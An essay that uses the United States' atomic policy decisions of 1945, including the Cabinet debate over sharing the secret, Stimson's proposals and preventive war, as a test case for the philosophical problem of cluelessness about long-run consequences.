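# Why It Is Hard to Tell Whether a Policy Will Do Good in the Long Run: The Atomic Decisions of 1945 as a Test Case

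## The question and the decisions of 1945

People who defend a policy on a powerful technology usually point to the good they expect from it, mostly in the next few years. The effects over decades can be much larger than the early ones and can be in the opposite direction, which makes it hard to tell whether the policy is good. The decisions the United States made about atomic energy in 1945 and the years just after illustrate this difficulty. The people who made them knew the effects would last for a very long time, and eighty years later people still disagree about which decisions were right.

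In the autumn of 1945, which policy should a well-informed person in Washington have supported if they wanted atomic energy to turn out well for the world, and how could they have known? President Harry Truman put much the same question to his Cabinet on 21 September. According to the notes in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945), Henry Stimson, the retiring Secretary of War, held that the country had no secret to give away, since "the secret will give itself away". Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed and saw no alternative. Treasury Secretary Fred Vinson objected that the United States might give everything and receive nothing, and recalled that the country had scrapped its navy and then slept until Japan attacked. Attorney General Tom Clark wanted to keep carrying a big stick. J. A. Krug, who ran the War Production Board, sided with Stimson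 but wanted to wait six months before deciding so that everybody could cool off.

Stimson himself reached two opposite answers that summer. In an unofficial paper to Truman on 21 July, he urged the country to go slowly in any disclosure to Russia until Russia put a promised constitution into effect. By 11 September, in the *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), he had decided that using the bomb to press for internal change would not work, and that Russians would resent the demand enough to make the change less likely. His aim was the same in both papers, but his guess about how the Soviet government would react had changed.

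### From fission to the Soviet bomb

In December 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus and releases some of its energy. If each split also frees enough neutrons to split more nuclei, a chain reaction follows, which makes a bomb possible. Albert Einstein alerted President Franklin Roosevelt to this possibility in August 1939. In 1942 the Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District, known as the Manhattan Project (Department of Energy, *Timeline of Events*). The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that the project took about 0.4 percent of national output at its peak.

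The project's scientists set off the first device in the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan surrendered within a week. According to Ord, the Hiroshima bomb killed 70,000 people immediately and 140,000 within five months, and the Nagasaki bomb killed about 60 percent as many.

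The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had already persuaded Roosevelt, in 1944, that the Soviets should learn of the weapon before anyone used it, but Winston Churchill rejected the idea. The proposals for international control made in 1945 and 1946 would have put dangerous atomic activities under an international authority. On 15 November 1945 Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada called for a United Nations commission to work out a plan. In June 1946 the United States presented its own, the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union opposed. On 1 August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which put the whole American atomic program under a civilian commission.

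The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic device on 29 August 1949. Truman told the public that the development of atomic energy by other nations "was to be expected" (*Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*, 1949).

### The policies and the hopes behind them

Supporters of using the bomb without warning hoped that the shock would make Japan surrender and save more lives than the bomb took. Stimson (1947) defended its use on these grounds in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*. Military planners had told him to expect over a million American casualties if the invasion of Japan ran its full course. The Interim Committee, which advised the President on the bomb, had considered a demonstration in an uninhabited place. It rejected the idea partly because a dud after a public announcement would have been worse than no demonstration, and because there were so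 few bombs.

The project's scientists were divided, in good part over the long run. In June, four physicists described the disagreement in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). Those who favored a purely technical demonstration wanted to outlaw the weapon and feared that using it would prejudice later negotiations. Others expected military use to improve the international outlook, because they cared more about preventing war than about eliminating this one weapon. The panel's own view was closer to the second group's. Our person in Washington could hardly have found better-informed advisers, but the panel disclaimed any "special competence" in the political, social and military problems that atomic power raised.

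Supporters of secrecy under national control hoped that a lasting American lead would keep the country safe and the world at peace. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, wrote nearly the same thing in the April 1945 *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*. Truman gave a more defensive reason in his statement of 6 August, saying the government would withhold the technical processes while it looked for ways to protect the country and the world from "the danger of sudden destruction". In polls from late September 1945, cited in the Department of Energy history *Search for a Policy on International Control* (OSTI), some 70 percent of the public and over 90 percent of the congressmen questioned objected to sharing atomic secrets. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, also hoped the monopoly would make the Soviets easier to deal with. He tried to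 use it as leverage at the London conference of foreign ministers that autumn, failed, and came home disillusioned with the bomb as a diplomatic weapon.

Supporters of international control hoped to prevent an arms race and so secure permanent peace. Stimson proposed a direct offer to Moscow. The United States would stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same, it might impound the bombs it had, and none of the three would use one in war unless all three consented. Approaching Moscow early meant relying on Soviet good faith and might bring a Soviet bomb a little sooner. But Stimson thought that negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would increase Soviet distrust, and that a distrustful Soviet Union would build the bomb anyway and then be much harder to bind by any agreement. He judged this second danger greater because he wanted a bargain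 that would save civilization "not for five or for twenty years, but forever". His successor, Robert Patterson, agreed. In the *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, he reasoned that if Russia could build a bomb unaided in four to twenty years, as the project's experts advised, then policy had to assume that the monopoly would end.

Even people who shared this hope disagreed about how to achieve it. Vannevar Bush, the government's chief science adviser, proposed that nations first open their laboratories to foreign scientists, then exchange practical information under inspection, and only then renounce atomic weapons, all through the United Nations. Stimson had warned against working through the United Nations. Truman and Byrnes preferred Bush's plan, partly because, according to OSTI, it let them put off dealing directly with the Soviets.

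A preventive war is one started to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have. Its advocates hoped that a war, or a credible threat of one, while the United States was far ahead would prevent a much worse war later. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, finds it reasonably clear from the record that the philosopher publicly advocated a form of preventive war, and commentators take his purpose to have been to force the Soviets into a world government. Gentile notes that the idea became widespread among American military planners, though leaders were often cryptic about it because it meant striking first. The argument continued after the United States lost its atomic monopoly. *Time*'s *Background For War* (1950) gave the case in favor, which was that effective American superiority would never again be so great.

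Two more policies came later. Supporters of sharing civilian technology, which President Dwight Eisenhower offered in 1953 under the name Atoms for Peace, hoped that other countries would give up weapons in return for help with peaceful uses. Supporters of safety regulation hoped that rules for reactors and materials would protect the public from accidents and radiation while the industry grew. Both ideas had already come up in some form in 1945 and 1946. Abe Fortas, the Under Secretary of the Interior, told the September Cabinet meeting that the bomb would not stay secret for long once industry used the principles of atomic energy. Congress forbade the new commission to supply fissionable material to anyone who failed to meet its safety standards.

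These options were not exclusive, and Truman's policy mixed them. In his message to Congress of 3 October, which the Truman Library (1945) reproduces, he asked for national control by a commission, proposed international talks, and ruled out disclosing how to manufacture a bomb. The options he did not choose were also real possibilities. In October 1946 the physicist Richard Tolman wrote a classified analysis of whether to stop making bombs at once. Tolman saw drawbacks, but in Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Weekly Document 14 Tolman on the Immediate Cessation of Bomb Manufacture 1946* (2012) the historian Alex Wellerstein takes the analysis as a sign that stopping was still thinkable, as it would not be a few years later.

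Another option was to wait. According to State Department minutes from October 1945, Byrnes did not think anyone yet knew enough about atomic energy or the future world situation to discuss international cooperation. But if Stimson was right about Soviet distrust, a delay would change what Moscow was later willing to sign, so waiting would also have long-run effects.

### Words for the effects of a policy

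Suppose a town builds a bypass to take trucks off its main street. The long-run sign of that decision is whether its total effects, over decades or longer, are better or worse than those of the alternative, which here is leaving the roads alone. The counterfactual is what would have happened if the town had chosen differently, and no one can observe it. Thirty years later, the main street might still have been full of trucks, or it might have been free of them because the factory they served had closed.

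An unintended consequence is an effect the town did not aim at, whether good or bad, foreseen or not. The loss of passing trade for shops on the main street is unintended even if the shopkeepers predicted it. An unforeseen consequence is one the town did not expect, such as the embankment under the new road keeping a flood out of the houses behind it. A perverse effect is an unintended consequence that works against the policy's aim, as when the bypass attracts a warehouse whose trucks make the main street busier than before.

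People often treat "unintended" and "unforeseen" as the same thing, which is a serious mistake in the atomic case. Nobody at the Cabinet meeting wanted an arms race, but Stimson had warned Truman ten days earlier of a "secret armament race of a rather desperate character", and Truman repeated the thought to Congress in October. So if American policy did bring on the arms race, that consequence was foreseen, though unintended. The usual candidate for a perverse effect is Atoms for Peace. Summerscales (2026) holds in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that it led to independent weapons programs in France, India and Pakistan. This is a counterfactual claim, and it fails for any country that would have built the bomb without the help.

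### What a policy caused, whether it was good, and who could have known

People who argue about the decisions of 1945 tend to confuse three questions: what a policy caused, whether that was good on balance, and whether anyone could have known beforehand. Answering one does not answer the others.

The first question is whether the bomb caused Japan to surrender. Truman told Congress that it "certainly shortened the war". The U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Decision To Use the Atomic Bomb* records that critics soon questioned this, on the grounds that Japan was already beaten and on the verge of surrender. The Soviet Union also declared war on Japan after Hiroshima and attacked Manchuria on the day of the Nagasaki bomb. These events span only nine days, yet Ord finds it unclear whether the Soviets would have attacked when they did without the bomb, or whether their attack alone would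 have persuaded the Emperor to surrender.

Counterfactuals that span more years depend on more assumptions. *The Tragedy of the Einstein Letter and the Gaither Report*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks what would have happened had the bomb arrived a decade later. It argues that without the scientists' mistaken fear of a German bomb, the United States would not have rushed, and in peacetime would have struggled to justify the expense. The weapon might then have appeared only after Stalin's death in March 1953, when the prospects for international control may have been much better. Each step is plausible, but the conclusion depends on all of them. It also depends on Stalin's successors being more willing than he was to accept control when no one had yet seen what the weapon did to a city.

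Even if historians settled every causal question, it would still be unclear whether the result was good on balance. Before Hiroshima, most of the atomic scientists who worried about the matter thought that using the bomb would set a precedent for using it again. Edward Teller suggested in July 1945 that it might instead show people how terrible such weapons are and so make nuclear peace more likely. Ord presumes that both effects are real and does not know which is stronger. Judging the balance would require knowing the size of each effect. It would also require a way to weigh the people who died in 1945 against a change in the chance of a far larger war later on, and archives do not contain one.

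Ord separates judging a decision *ex ante*, by the information people had at the time, from judging it *ex post*, with hindsight. Einstein was judging *ex post* when he said after the war that he would have done nothing had he known that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Ord still thinks the race to build the bomb was reasonable *ex ante*, since Germany had an early start and spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. Bohr's plan to bring in the Soviets looks nearly harmless in hindsight, because Soviet spies already had the secrets. Bohr did not know that, and Ord leaves open whether the plan was a good idea given the information available at the time.

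It may also be that nobody could have known, in which case neither blame nor praise is relevant. Philosophers call it cluelessness when someone has no adequate ground to judge which of two acts will have the better total consequences. The U.S. Congress came close to admitting this about civilian atomic power. In the first section of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, it found that the effects on social, economic and political structures "cannot now be determined" and that any law on the subject would need revision from time to time. Congress passed the law despite this uncertainty because it more or less had to.

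### What the case is good for

Eighty years is long enough for some of the later effects to have appeared. The stakes were very high. Patterson passed on to Truman the scientists' warning that a war with more developed atomic bombs "may well mean the end of civilization". He also asked for a policy that would serve world peace for "the long-range future" and not merely for ten or twenty years, so it isn't unfair to hold these people to a long-run standard that they set themselves.

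The archives are also unusually open. The Department of Energy has committed to putting all thirty-six volumes of the Manhattan Project's internal history online, with some redactions. Burr (2009) used declassified papers to reconstruct how American agencies detected the Soviet test, and the Wilson Center has published Soviet documents from October 1945 that report on the American argument over sharing the atomic secret. We can therefore compare what people expected with what they later said they had expected, which is often impossible with other technologies.

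The main weakness of this case is that it happened only once. Ord calls the making of the bomb "something of a natural experiment" (an event outside the researcher's control that lets one compare places or times it affected differently), because all five major powers of the Second World War attempted it. Comparing their attempts helps answer questions about how to build a bomb, but helps very little with what to do afterwards. There was one American monopoly, one Stalin and one round of negotiations at the United Nations, and nobody can rerun events to see what Stimson's offer would have changed. Ord also warns that the development of such a technology depends partly on chance and might not turn out the same way twice.

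People also study the decisions of 1945 because their enormous effects made them famous. A case chosen for its large effects cannot show how often an ordinary policy has large delayed effects, or how often only the early effects matter. Selection also affects the record of the eighty years since. Historians have that record to study only because no nuclear war cut it short, so it would look fairly reassuring even if the world had come through by luck.

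## The philosophical argument that long-run effects cannot be known

Some philosophers argue that nobody can ever know whether an act does more good than harm in the long run, whether the act is dropping a bomb or helping a stranger across a road. If they are right, the advisers of 1945 were no worse placed to judge long-run effects than anyone else, and neither more archival evidence nor another eighty years of results would settle which atomic policy was best.

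The best-known version of this argument is in James Lenman's paper *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), which attacks consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Lenman argues that our acts have vast and lasting effects, and that the many we cannot foresee far outweigh the few we can. He concludes that consequences cannot guide us.

This is a problem for more than one school of philosophy. Greaves (2016) points out in *Cluelessness* that any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight, and people who defend a policy by its good effects give them a great deal.

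### Whether the effects last

Shiller (2020), in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, quotes a story Lenman used to illustrate the first premise. Around 100 BC, in what is now southern Germany, a bandit named Richard raids a village and kills everyone except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares on a whim. If Angie is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, then Richard's decision to spare her eventually led to the harm Hitler did to millions of people.

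An act can change which people come to exist. Angie's child has children with someone who would otherwise have had different children, and the number of changed people at least doubles, on average, with each generation. Much smaller acts do the same thing. In Greaves's example, someone stops to help an old lady across the road, which delays other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and the delay will almost certainly change which sperm fertilizes the egg. Everything that child goes on to do, and everything that follows from it, is then an effect of helping the old lady.

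Earlier consequentialists hoped that an act's remote effects would fade, like ripples on a pond. Greaves finds this implausible because the number of people whose identity depends on the act grows over time, and what one child does in a lifetime usually matters more than helping one person cross a road safely.

Shiller has a better argument for fading, which depends on there being real chance in the world. Before Richard decides, many futures are possible, and his decision rules some of them out. But the consequences of a routine act depend on countless coincidences and later events, any of which could change the course of history. So the futures that remain should resemble a random sample of those that were possible before, and large random samples from the same population resemble one another. Although Hitler himself could not have existed without Angie, someone much like him may have been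 about as likely either way.

The samples are certainly large. A deck of cards has about 10⁶⁷ orderings. Shiller estimates, very roughly, that the total well-being of everyone who will ever live could take about 10³¹ distinguishable values. If each ordering of one shuffled deck led to a different future, there would be about 10³⁶ futures for each possible value of total well-being.

A game with two coins shows how an influence can wear off. One coin lands heads 98 percent of the time, and the other lands tails just as often. The player switches coins whenever a toss lands against the coin's bias. The tenth toss has about an 83 percent chance of matching the starting coin's bias. By the hundredth toss, Shiller calculates, the chance is a little under 51 percent.

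This works because a later toss can reverse any earlier one. If the first tails ended the game, the choice of starting coin would matter enormously. A nuclear war that destroyed most of civilization would be an ending of that kind. Shiller limits the conclusion to routine acts and allows that some special acts have lasting effects, and it's hard to think of better candidates than the decisions of 1945. The argument also doesn't apply if the world is deterministic, because it relies on real chance.

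Some evidence suggests that even violent events can leave few traces. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's *The Scope of Longtermism* describes studies of bombed cities in Japan and Vietnam that detected no effect on population, poverty or consumption half a century later. But these studies concern what happened to the cities. If the bombing of Hiroshima changed how willing governments everywhere were to use the weapon again, comparing bombed and unbombed cities would not reveal that.

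How long an effect lasts therefore varies from case to case, and *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (Tarsney 2023) offers a way to calculate what persistence is worth. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our acts might affect the very distant future. Tarsney compares two ways of spending a million dollars. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, one is a public health program that adds an expected 10,000 years of healthy life, and the other is research to prevent a pandemic that could end civilization. The benefit of the research lasts only until an outside event nullifies it, such as a later catastrophe that destroys the civilization the research saved, or something that would have produced the same good outcome anyway. For each future year, the model multiplies the value of civilization by the chance that no such event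 has yet happened, then adds up the results.

A stripped-down version is easy to work by hand. Suppose a policy raises the chance of some lasting good state, such as a working arms-control regime, by 1 percentage point. Once the state exists, outside events end it with probability *r* each year. The chance that it survives any given year is 1 − *r*, so its expected length in years is

1 + (1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + … = 1/*r*.

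The policy's expected gain is a hundredth of that, or 0.01/*r* years of the good state. If *r* is 1 percent, the state lasts a hundred years on average and the policy gains one year of it. If *r* is 0.01 percent, the state lasts ten thousand years on average and the policy gains a hundred. The policy and its immediate effect are the same in both cases, and only the assumption about later events differs. Nobody can test an assumption about the next ten thousand years.

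The result also depends heavily on unlikely assumptions. If someone is 99 percent sure that *r* is 1 percent but leaves a 1 percent chance that it is one in a million, the likely value adds about one year to the expected gain and the unlikely value adds a hundred. Nearly all of the gain then comes from a hypothesis this person thinks is almost certainly false. Tarsney reaches a mixed conclusion for much the same reason. The case for longtermism looks robust for people who simply maximize expected value, but on some plausible views of the world it depends on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

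The formula is useful for reading the arguments of 1945. Patterson's experts gave the Soviet Union four to twenty years to build a bomb, which corresponds to an *r* of between 25 and 5 percent for the American monopoly. A policy that made such a monopoly one percentage point more likely would gain two to ten weeks of it on average. Stimson, who wanted a bargain that would last forever, was in effect hoping for an *r* close to zero, which no treaty had ever come near. The monopoly's effects continued after it ended. If secrecy made Soviet leaders more distrustful, the distrust could outlast the secret by decades and would need its own *r*.

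### Foresight and hindsight

The second premise, that we cannot foresee most effects, is hard to deny for a single act. Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, argues that, for statistical reasons, we can still have good grounds to believe that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if we know very little about what will follow from any one instance. A casino, for example, can predict its yearly takings well even though it can hardly predict the next spin of the wheel.

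This seems right about promises, vaccinations and seat belts, where people have acted the same way many times and someone has recorded the results. It helps much less with the decisions of 1945. One can ask how disclosing military secrets or making generous offers to rivals has usually turned out, but no earlier offer concerned a weapon that could destroy a city. Truman's advisers would have disagreed about whether the atomic case belonged to the same pattern as the earlier ones.

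Waiting to see what happens helps less than one might expect. In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. Seven years later, Dennett (1986) asked in *The Moral First Aid Manual* whether it was good or bad that this had happened. Such an accident costs money and frightens people, but it may also make other reactors safer, or lead utilities to burn more coal. Researchers have since tried to measure some of the effects of nuclear accidents. Dennett asked whether a planner whose plan had some probability of leading to the meltdown should count that result as strongly negative or strongly positive. He thought nobody could yet say, and doubted that waiting any particular length of time would settle the question.

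To explain why, Dennett compared the planner to a chess program. A program can search only so many moves ahead, and a position that looks good at one depth may look disastrous two moves later. Programmers reduce the danger by having the program search past any series of captures until the board is quiet. Chess also has checkmate, a definite result from which one can work backwards to the value of earlier moves. Life has no such end point, and Dennett saw no reliable counterpart to waiting for quiet, since years of quiet after the Three Mile Island accident had not made clear whether it was good or bad overall.

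Lenman's bandit could not have foreseen the harm because it lay two thousand years off and depended on a long line of descendants. In Dennett's example, some of the important effects are already visible, but they point in opposite directions, and whether the good outweighs the bad depends on when one stops counting. The atomic decisions look much more like Dennett's example. Someone judging Truman's policy during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would probably have been harsher than someone judging it in 1991, when the Soviet Union dissolved without a nuclear war, and there is no reason to think 1991 was the right year to stop counting.

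How much we can foresee also depends on how far ahead we look. Schwitzgebel argues in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* that we cannot justifiably say whether even nuclear war or human extinction would be more likely to do harm than good a billion or more years from now. One can accept this and still be confident that a nuclear war in 1950 would have made the following fifty years much worse. Truman's Cabinet was concerned with a far shorter period than Schwitzgebel's. Dennett's difficulty is more troubling for policy because it arises within a few decades.

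### Whether unforeseen effects swamp the rest

If many effects last and we cannot foresee them, the good ones and the bad ones are unlikely to cancel out. Greaves shows this with a result from the theory of random walks. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each as likely to add one unit of value as to take one away, the average total is zero, but the actual total will typically be about 80 units above or below zero. That distance grows with the square root of the number of effects. A foreseen benefit of one unit will therefore almost never decide whether the act turned out for the best.

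Greaves accepts that if we know of nothing more than a modest foreseen difference between two acts, we can never be much more than 50 percent confident about which will actually have the better consequences.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"*, a handout for an ethics course, uses this problem to argue against the theory that the right act is the one with the best actual consequences. Starting the Holocaust vastly changed who came to exist afterwards, so its total consequences are also impossible to know. If the theory were true, nobody could tell whether Hitler acted wrongly. Since we can tell, the handout concludes that the theory is false.

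Most consequentialists avoid this conclusion by judging an act on its expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For all anyone knows, helping the old lady might lead to an extra murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but leaving her at the curb might lead to one in just the same ways. If the two possibilities are equally probable, they don't affect which act has the higher expected value, and helping her is better because it gets her across safely.

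Lenman objects that this reply depends on the principle of indifference, the rule that two possibilities should get the same probability if you have no more reason to believe one than the other. Applied without restriction, the rule leads to contradictions, because there is more than one way to divide up the possibilities. Someone with no idea how Moscow would answer an offer in September 1945 could divide the possibilities into acceptance and refusal and give each a probability of one half. But they could also divide them into acceptance, polite refusal and hostile refusal, which would give acceptance a probability of only one third. Many philosophers have concluded that the principle is false.

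Greaves thinks this goes too far. The contradictions show that a completely general principle is false, but a restricted version could still be true, even if nobody has formulated it yet. Doctors interpreting medical trials routinely start from a "flat" prior probability, which is a form of indifference, and patients are happy to follow their advice. The rule seems safe to apply to the case of the old lady because every story in which helping her leads to disaster has an exact counterpart in which not helping her does. Someone who gave one story a probability of 0.9 and its counterpart 0.1, while admitting they had no reason for the difference, would surely be making a mistake.

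Lenman also regards a foreseen benefit as a drop in the ocean compared with everything that will follow. This comparison seems weaker than it first appears because, as the MIT handout notes, a human life does not become less valuable when other lives are also at stake. The size of the later effects matters only if we have some reason to think they favor one option over another.

### When ignorance is lopsided

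Sometimes we do have such reasons, and they conflict. Greaves therefore distinguishes two kinds of cluelessness. In simple cluelessness, the unknown effects are symmetrical between the options, as with the old lady. In complex cluelessness, we have some reasons to think that the less foreseeable effects of one option would tend to be substantially better, other reasons to think the same about the alternative, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

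Greaves's main example is a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria. Charity evaluators can estimate fairly well how many young children the nets save. Saving them also changes the size of the population for decades, because those children have children of their own and because parents adjust how many children they have when fewer die. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so the principle of indifference does not apply. The total effect of the population change could easily be larger than the benefit to the children saved. Some critics also worry that foreign-funded health services make governments less inclined to provide their own.

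Yim argues in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is more of a problem than Greaves believes. Where the line falls is certainly open to doubt. Helping an old lady across the road may keep her alive a little longer, encourage onlookers to be kind, and take time from some other good deed. These are all systematic effects with no exact counterpart on the other side, and perhaps nearly every simple case becomes complex on close inspection. Even so, the reasons on each side can be very weak or very strong, and that difference of degree is enough to distinguish helping her across the road from dropping the bomb.

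One suggestion, which Greaves explores, is that someone facing a complex case should have an imprecise credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a range of probabilities instead of a single number. If the evidence does not favor 0.48 over 0.52, a reasonable person includes both in the range and stays neutral between them.

Consider a policy with a sure gain of 10 and a long-run effect of either +1000 or −1000. If *p* is the probability that the long-run effect is good, the expected total is

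10 + 1000*p* − 1000(1 − *p*) = 2000*p* − 990.

With a probability of exactly 0.5, the long-run terms cancel and the expected total is +10. This is how the expected-value reply treats the case of the old lady. With an imprecise credence of 0.45 to 0.55, the expected total ranges from −90 to +110. The evidence favors neither end of that range, so we can't determine whether the expected total is positive or negative.

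Raising the sure gain from 10 to 20 would not help, because the range would still run from −80 to +120. If the two options were equal in value, by contrast, any small bonus added to one would make it better. Greaves makes a related point with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved because it could not choose between two equally good piles of hay. A sensible donkey would just pick one, but people who cannot tell whether a policy will do enormous good or enormous harm do not feel that their problem is like the donkey's.

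The total changes sign when *p* is 0.495, so evidence that moved the whole range above that value would make the policy good in expectation, even if nobody knew *p* exactly. A range of 0.50 to 0.60, for example, would give totals from +10 to +210. It would also help to learn that the long-run effect fades. If it were only +50 or −50, the original range of 0.45 to 0.55 would give a total between +5 and +15, and the policy would be good in expectation for any *p* in that range. Whether we are clueless about a policy therefore depends partly on how long its effects last, because a short-lived effect can be quite unpredictable without doing much damage to our judgment.

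Not everyone accepts imprecise credences. An orthodox Bayesian would tell our adviser to settle on a precise probability and maximize expected value, and Greaves concedes that this may be right. But the decision would then depend on a number chosen only to make the calculation possible. Two advisers with the same evidence would recommend opposite policies if one settled on 0.49 and the other on 0.50. In *Simplifying Cluelessness*, Trammell (2019) sketches an account without imprecise credences, for people who find them hard to motivate, and still concludes that the standard tools of decision theory cannot handle the problem. The problem therefore does not seem to result only from representing beliefs as imprecise credences.

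### Why the choices of 1945 look complex

Greaves counts large government decisions, such as whether to go to war, among the complex cases, and in lecture slides lists choosing a national policy alongside choosing a career or a diet. A fairly easy test can be applied to the atomic decisions. If a story about how an act would affect the future is just as plausible when the act is swapped for its alternative, the cluelessness is simple.

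Truman could have met his Cabinet on the following Monday instead of Friday 21 September. This would have changed some people's journeys and, eventually, which people came to exist. But any disaster one imagines following from the Monday meeting could equally well have followed from the Friday one, so the choice of date passes the test.

The scientists feared that using the bomb would set a precedent, while Teller suggested that the horror would help to keep the peace. Neither story remains plausible if we swap use and non-use, because leaving the bomb unused would not have set a precedent for using it or shown anyone what it did to a city. Both stories are reasonable and describe a definite mechanism, but they point in opposite directions. Stimson's offer to Moscow raises the same problem, because making it risked an earlier Soviet bomb and withholding it risked a more distrustful Soviet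 Union. Stimson may have been right to fear the distrust more, but he had no common scale on which to compare the two risks and show Vinson that he was right.

A well-informed adviser could reasonably have held a wide range of probabilities here, perhaps wider than 0.45 to 0.55. Even the physicists who advised the Interim Committee claimed no special competence on the political questions. If the bomb did shorten the war, the sure gain was large in human terms, but the effect on the chance of a later nuclear war involved far more lives.

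Giving even a range of probabilities requires listing the possibilities, and in 1945 nobody had thought of some of the important ones. Scientists did not describe nuclear winter, the cooling of the climate by smoke from burning cities, until the early 1980s, so an adviser in 1945 could not have assigned it a probability. Philosophers call this problem unawareness. It is worse than not knowing the odds, and reserving a little probability for "something else" does little to help, since nobody can say whether that would be good or bad.

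In *Maximal Cluelessness*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues that people who care about the whole future may have no grounds to prefer the charity that saves the most lives now to one that does much less good. His argument assumes that our credences about the distant future are imprecise, covering a range of probabilities, and that we may choose any option unless some alternative is better on every probability in that range. Applied to Truman's Cabinet, the same reasoning would permit Stimson's offer, Clark's big stick and Krug's six-month wait, provided that each came out best on some reasonable view of the Soviets. One could instead ignore every effect one is clueless about and decide on the rest, but whether that rule is defensible is a further question about how to choose. It would be an odd way to think about the atomic bomb, since for Stimson and Patterson the long-run effects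 were the whole point of the discussion.

Greaves gives a reason to worry less about this problem. Ordinary choices, such as which job to accept or whether to have children, also involve strong, conflicting reasons that nobody can weigh precisely, yet most people make them without paralysis by relying on what they would call sensible judgment. Greaves suggests that either people make too much of the arbitrariness in cases like the bed nets, or conflicting reasons are not the real source of their discomfort there. In the atomic case, though, sensible people reached opposite conclusions, so appealing to sensible judgment does not settle whose judgment to trust.

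### Whether a theory of what matters has to guide us

Lenman's last step assumes that a moral theory is inadequate if people cannot use it. Consequentialists can deny this and blame our ignorance rather than the theory. A captain who has lost every chart and instrument may have no idea where the rocks are, but they still matter because they could sink the ship. Likewise, a policy's effects on people a century from now may matter as much as anything does, even if nobody can predict them.

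Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, defends consequentialism by comparing cluelessness to scepticism about the external world. Most philosophers still believe that the world exists independently of us, even though we might be unable to prove what it is really like. Dorsey argues that cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than this possibility troubles those philosophers.

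These replies seem fairly convincing as a defense of the theory, but they are no help to someone who has to advise the President within days. Dennett compared consequentialism to the stock-market advice to buy low and sell high, which is a great idea in principle but useless in practice. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson objected that neither piece of advice is strictly empty, since someone who wanted to lose money should do the opposite, and Dennett agreed. Knowing what to aim for is useful, but nearly all of Truman's advisers were already aiming for peace and security.

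One could also try to reduce the problem by counting fewer things as effects. In everyday talk, we often treat another person's free choice as breaking a chain of causes. On that view, the Soviet bomb was Stalin's doing and not an effect of American policy. The MIT handout mentions this reply but casts doubt on whether it is in the spirit of consequentialism, since our reasons to help famine victims do not seem to depend on whether a corrupt government or a drought caused the famine. The reply would be especially unhelpful for foreign policy, because the main purpose of an offer to Moscow was to change what the Soviet leaders would freely choose to do.

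### Whether there is anything to know

The argument so far assumes that there is a fact about what would have happened otherwise, even if we cannot know it. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, doubts that there is such a fact. Suppose you help the old lady instead of going to the pub. If you had gone to the pub and someone had then tossed a fair coin, it might have landed heads or it might have landed tails. Hájek concludes that it is false that it would have landed heads, and also false that it would have landed tails. Some philosophers call such claims indeterminate rather than false, but they agree that the claims are not true. Which child is conceived is a matter of chance in the same way, so there is no truth about which people would have existed if you had gone to the pub, or about how well their lives would have gone.

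The idea does not obviously hold even if determinism is true. There are many ways of going to the pub, and arriving a thousandth of a second later might lead to a different history, so no single history follows from a loose description of the act. We could describe the act exactly, but then nobody could choose to do it, because nobody can time an arrival to the millisecond. Hájek calls this second problem clumsiness, and it would remain even if God told us which exact arrival led to the best future. And an exact description of one person's movements would still leave out nearly all of the world on which later history depends.

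Other philosophers hold that there is always a fact about what would have happened, even if we cannot discover it. Hájek takes this view seriously but disagrees. Lenman, too, briefly wondered whether talk of such vast historical counterfactuals might be "metaphysical nonsense on stilts".

The dispute affects claims about what would have happened in 1945 "if Truman had made Stimson's offer." That phrase covers many possible cases, because the offer could have come in September or December, its terms could have been generous or grudging, and the mood in the Kremlin could have varied. Chance also affected the events that did take place. The aircraft that bombed Nagasaki had gone first to Kokura, where the crew could not see the target. If Hájek is right, it may be untrue that Stimson's offer would have prevented the arms race and also untrue that it would have failed. Historians who argue for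 either claim would then be looking for a fact that does not exist.

Even so, one can still compare policies by comparing chances. One can ask whether an offer would have made agreement more likely, and by roughly how much, without supposing that there is a complete alternative history to discover. Hájek gives an example of why this is often the better question. A psychopath thinks about connecting a doomsday device that will go off if a fair coin lands heads. Connecting it would be monstrous, even though it is not true that billions of people would die if he did, since the coin might land tails. Likewise, if one of the policies of 1945 raised the chance of a nuclear war, that counts heavily against it even though no such war followed. Eighty years without one are only weak evidence that the chance was low.

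## What the early atomic controls led to

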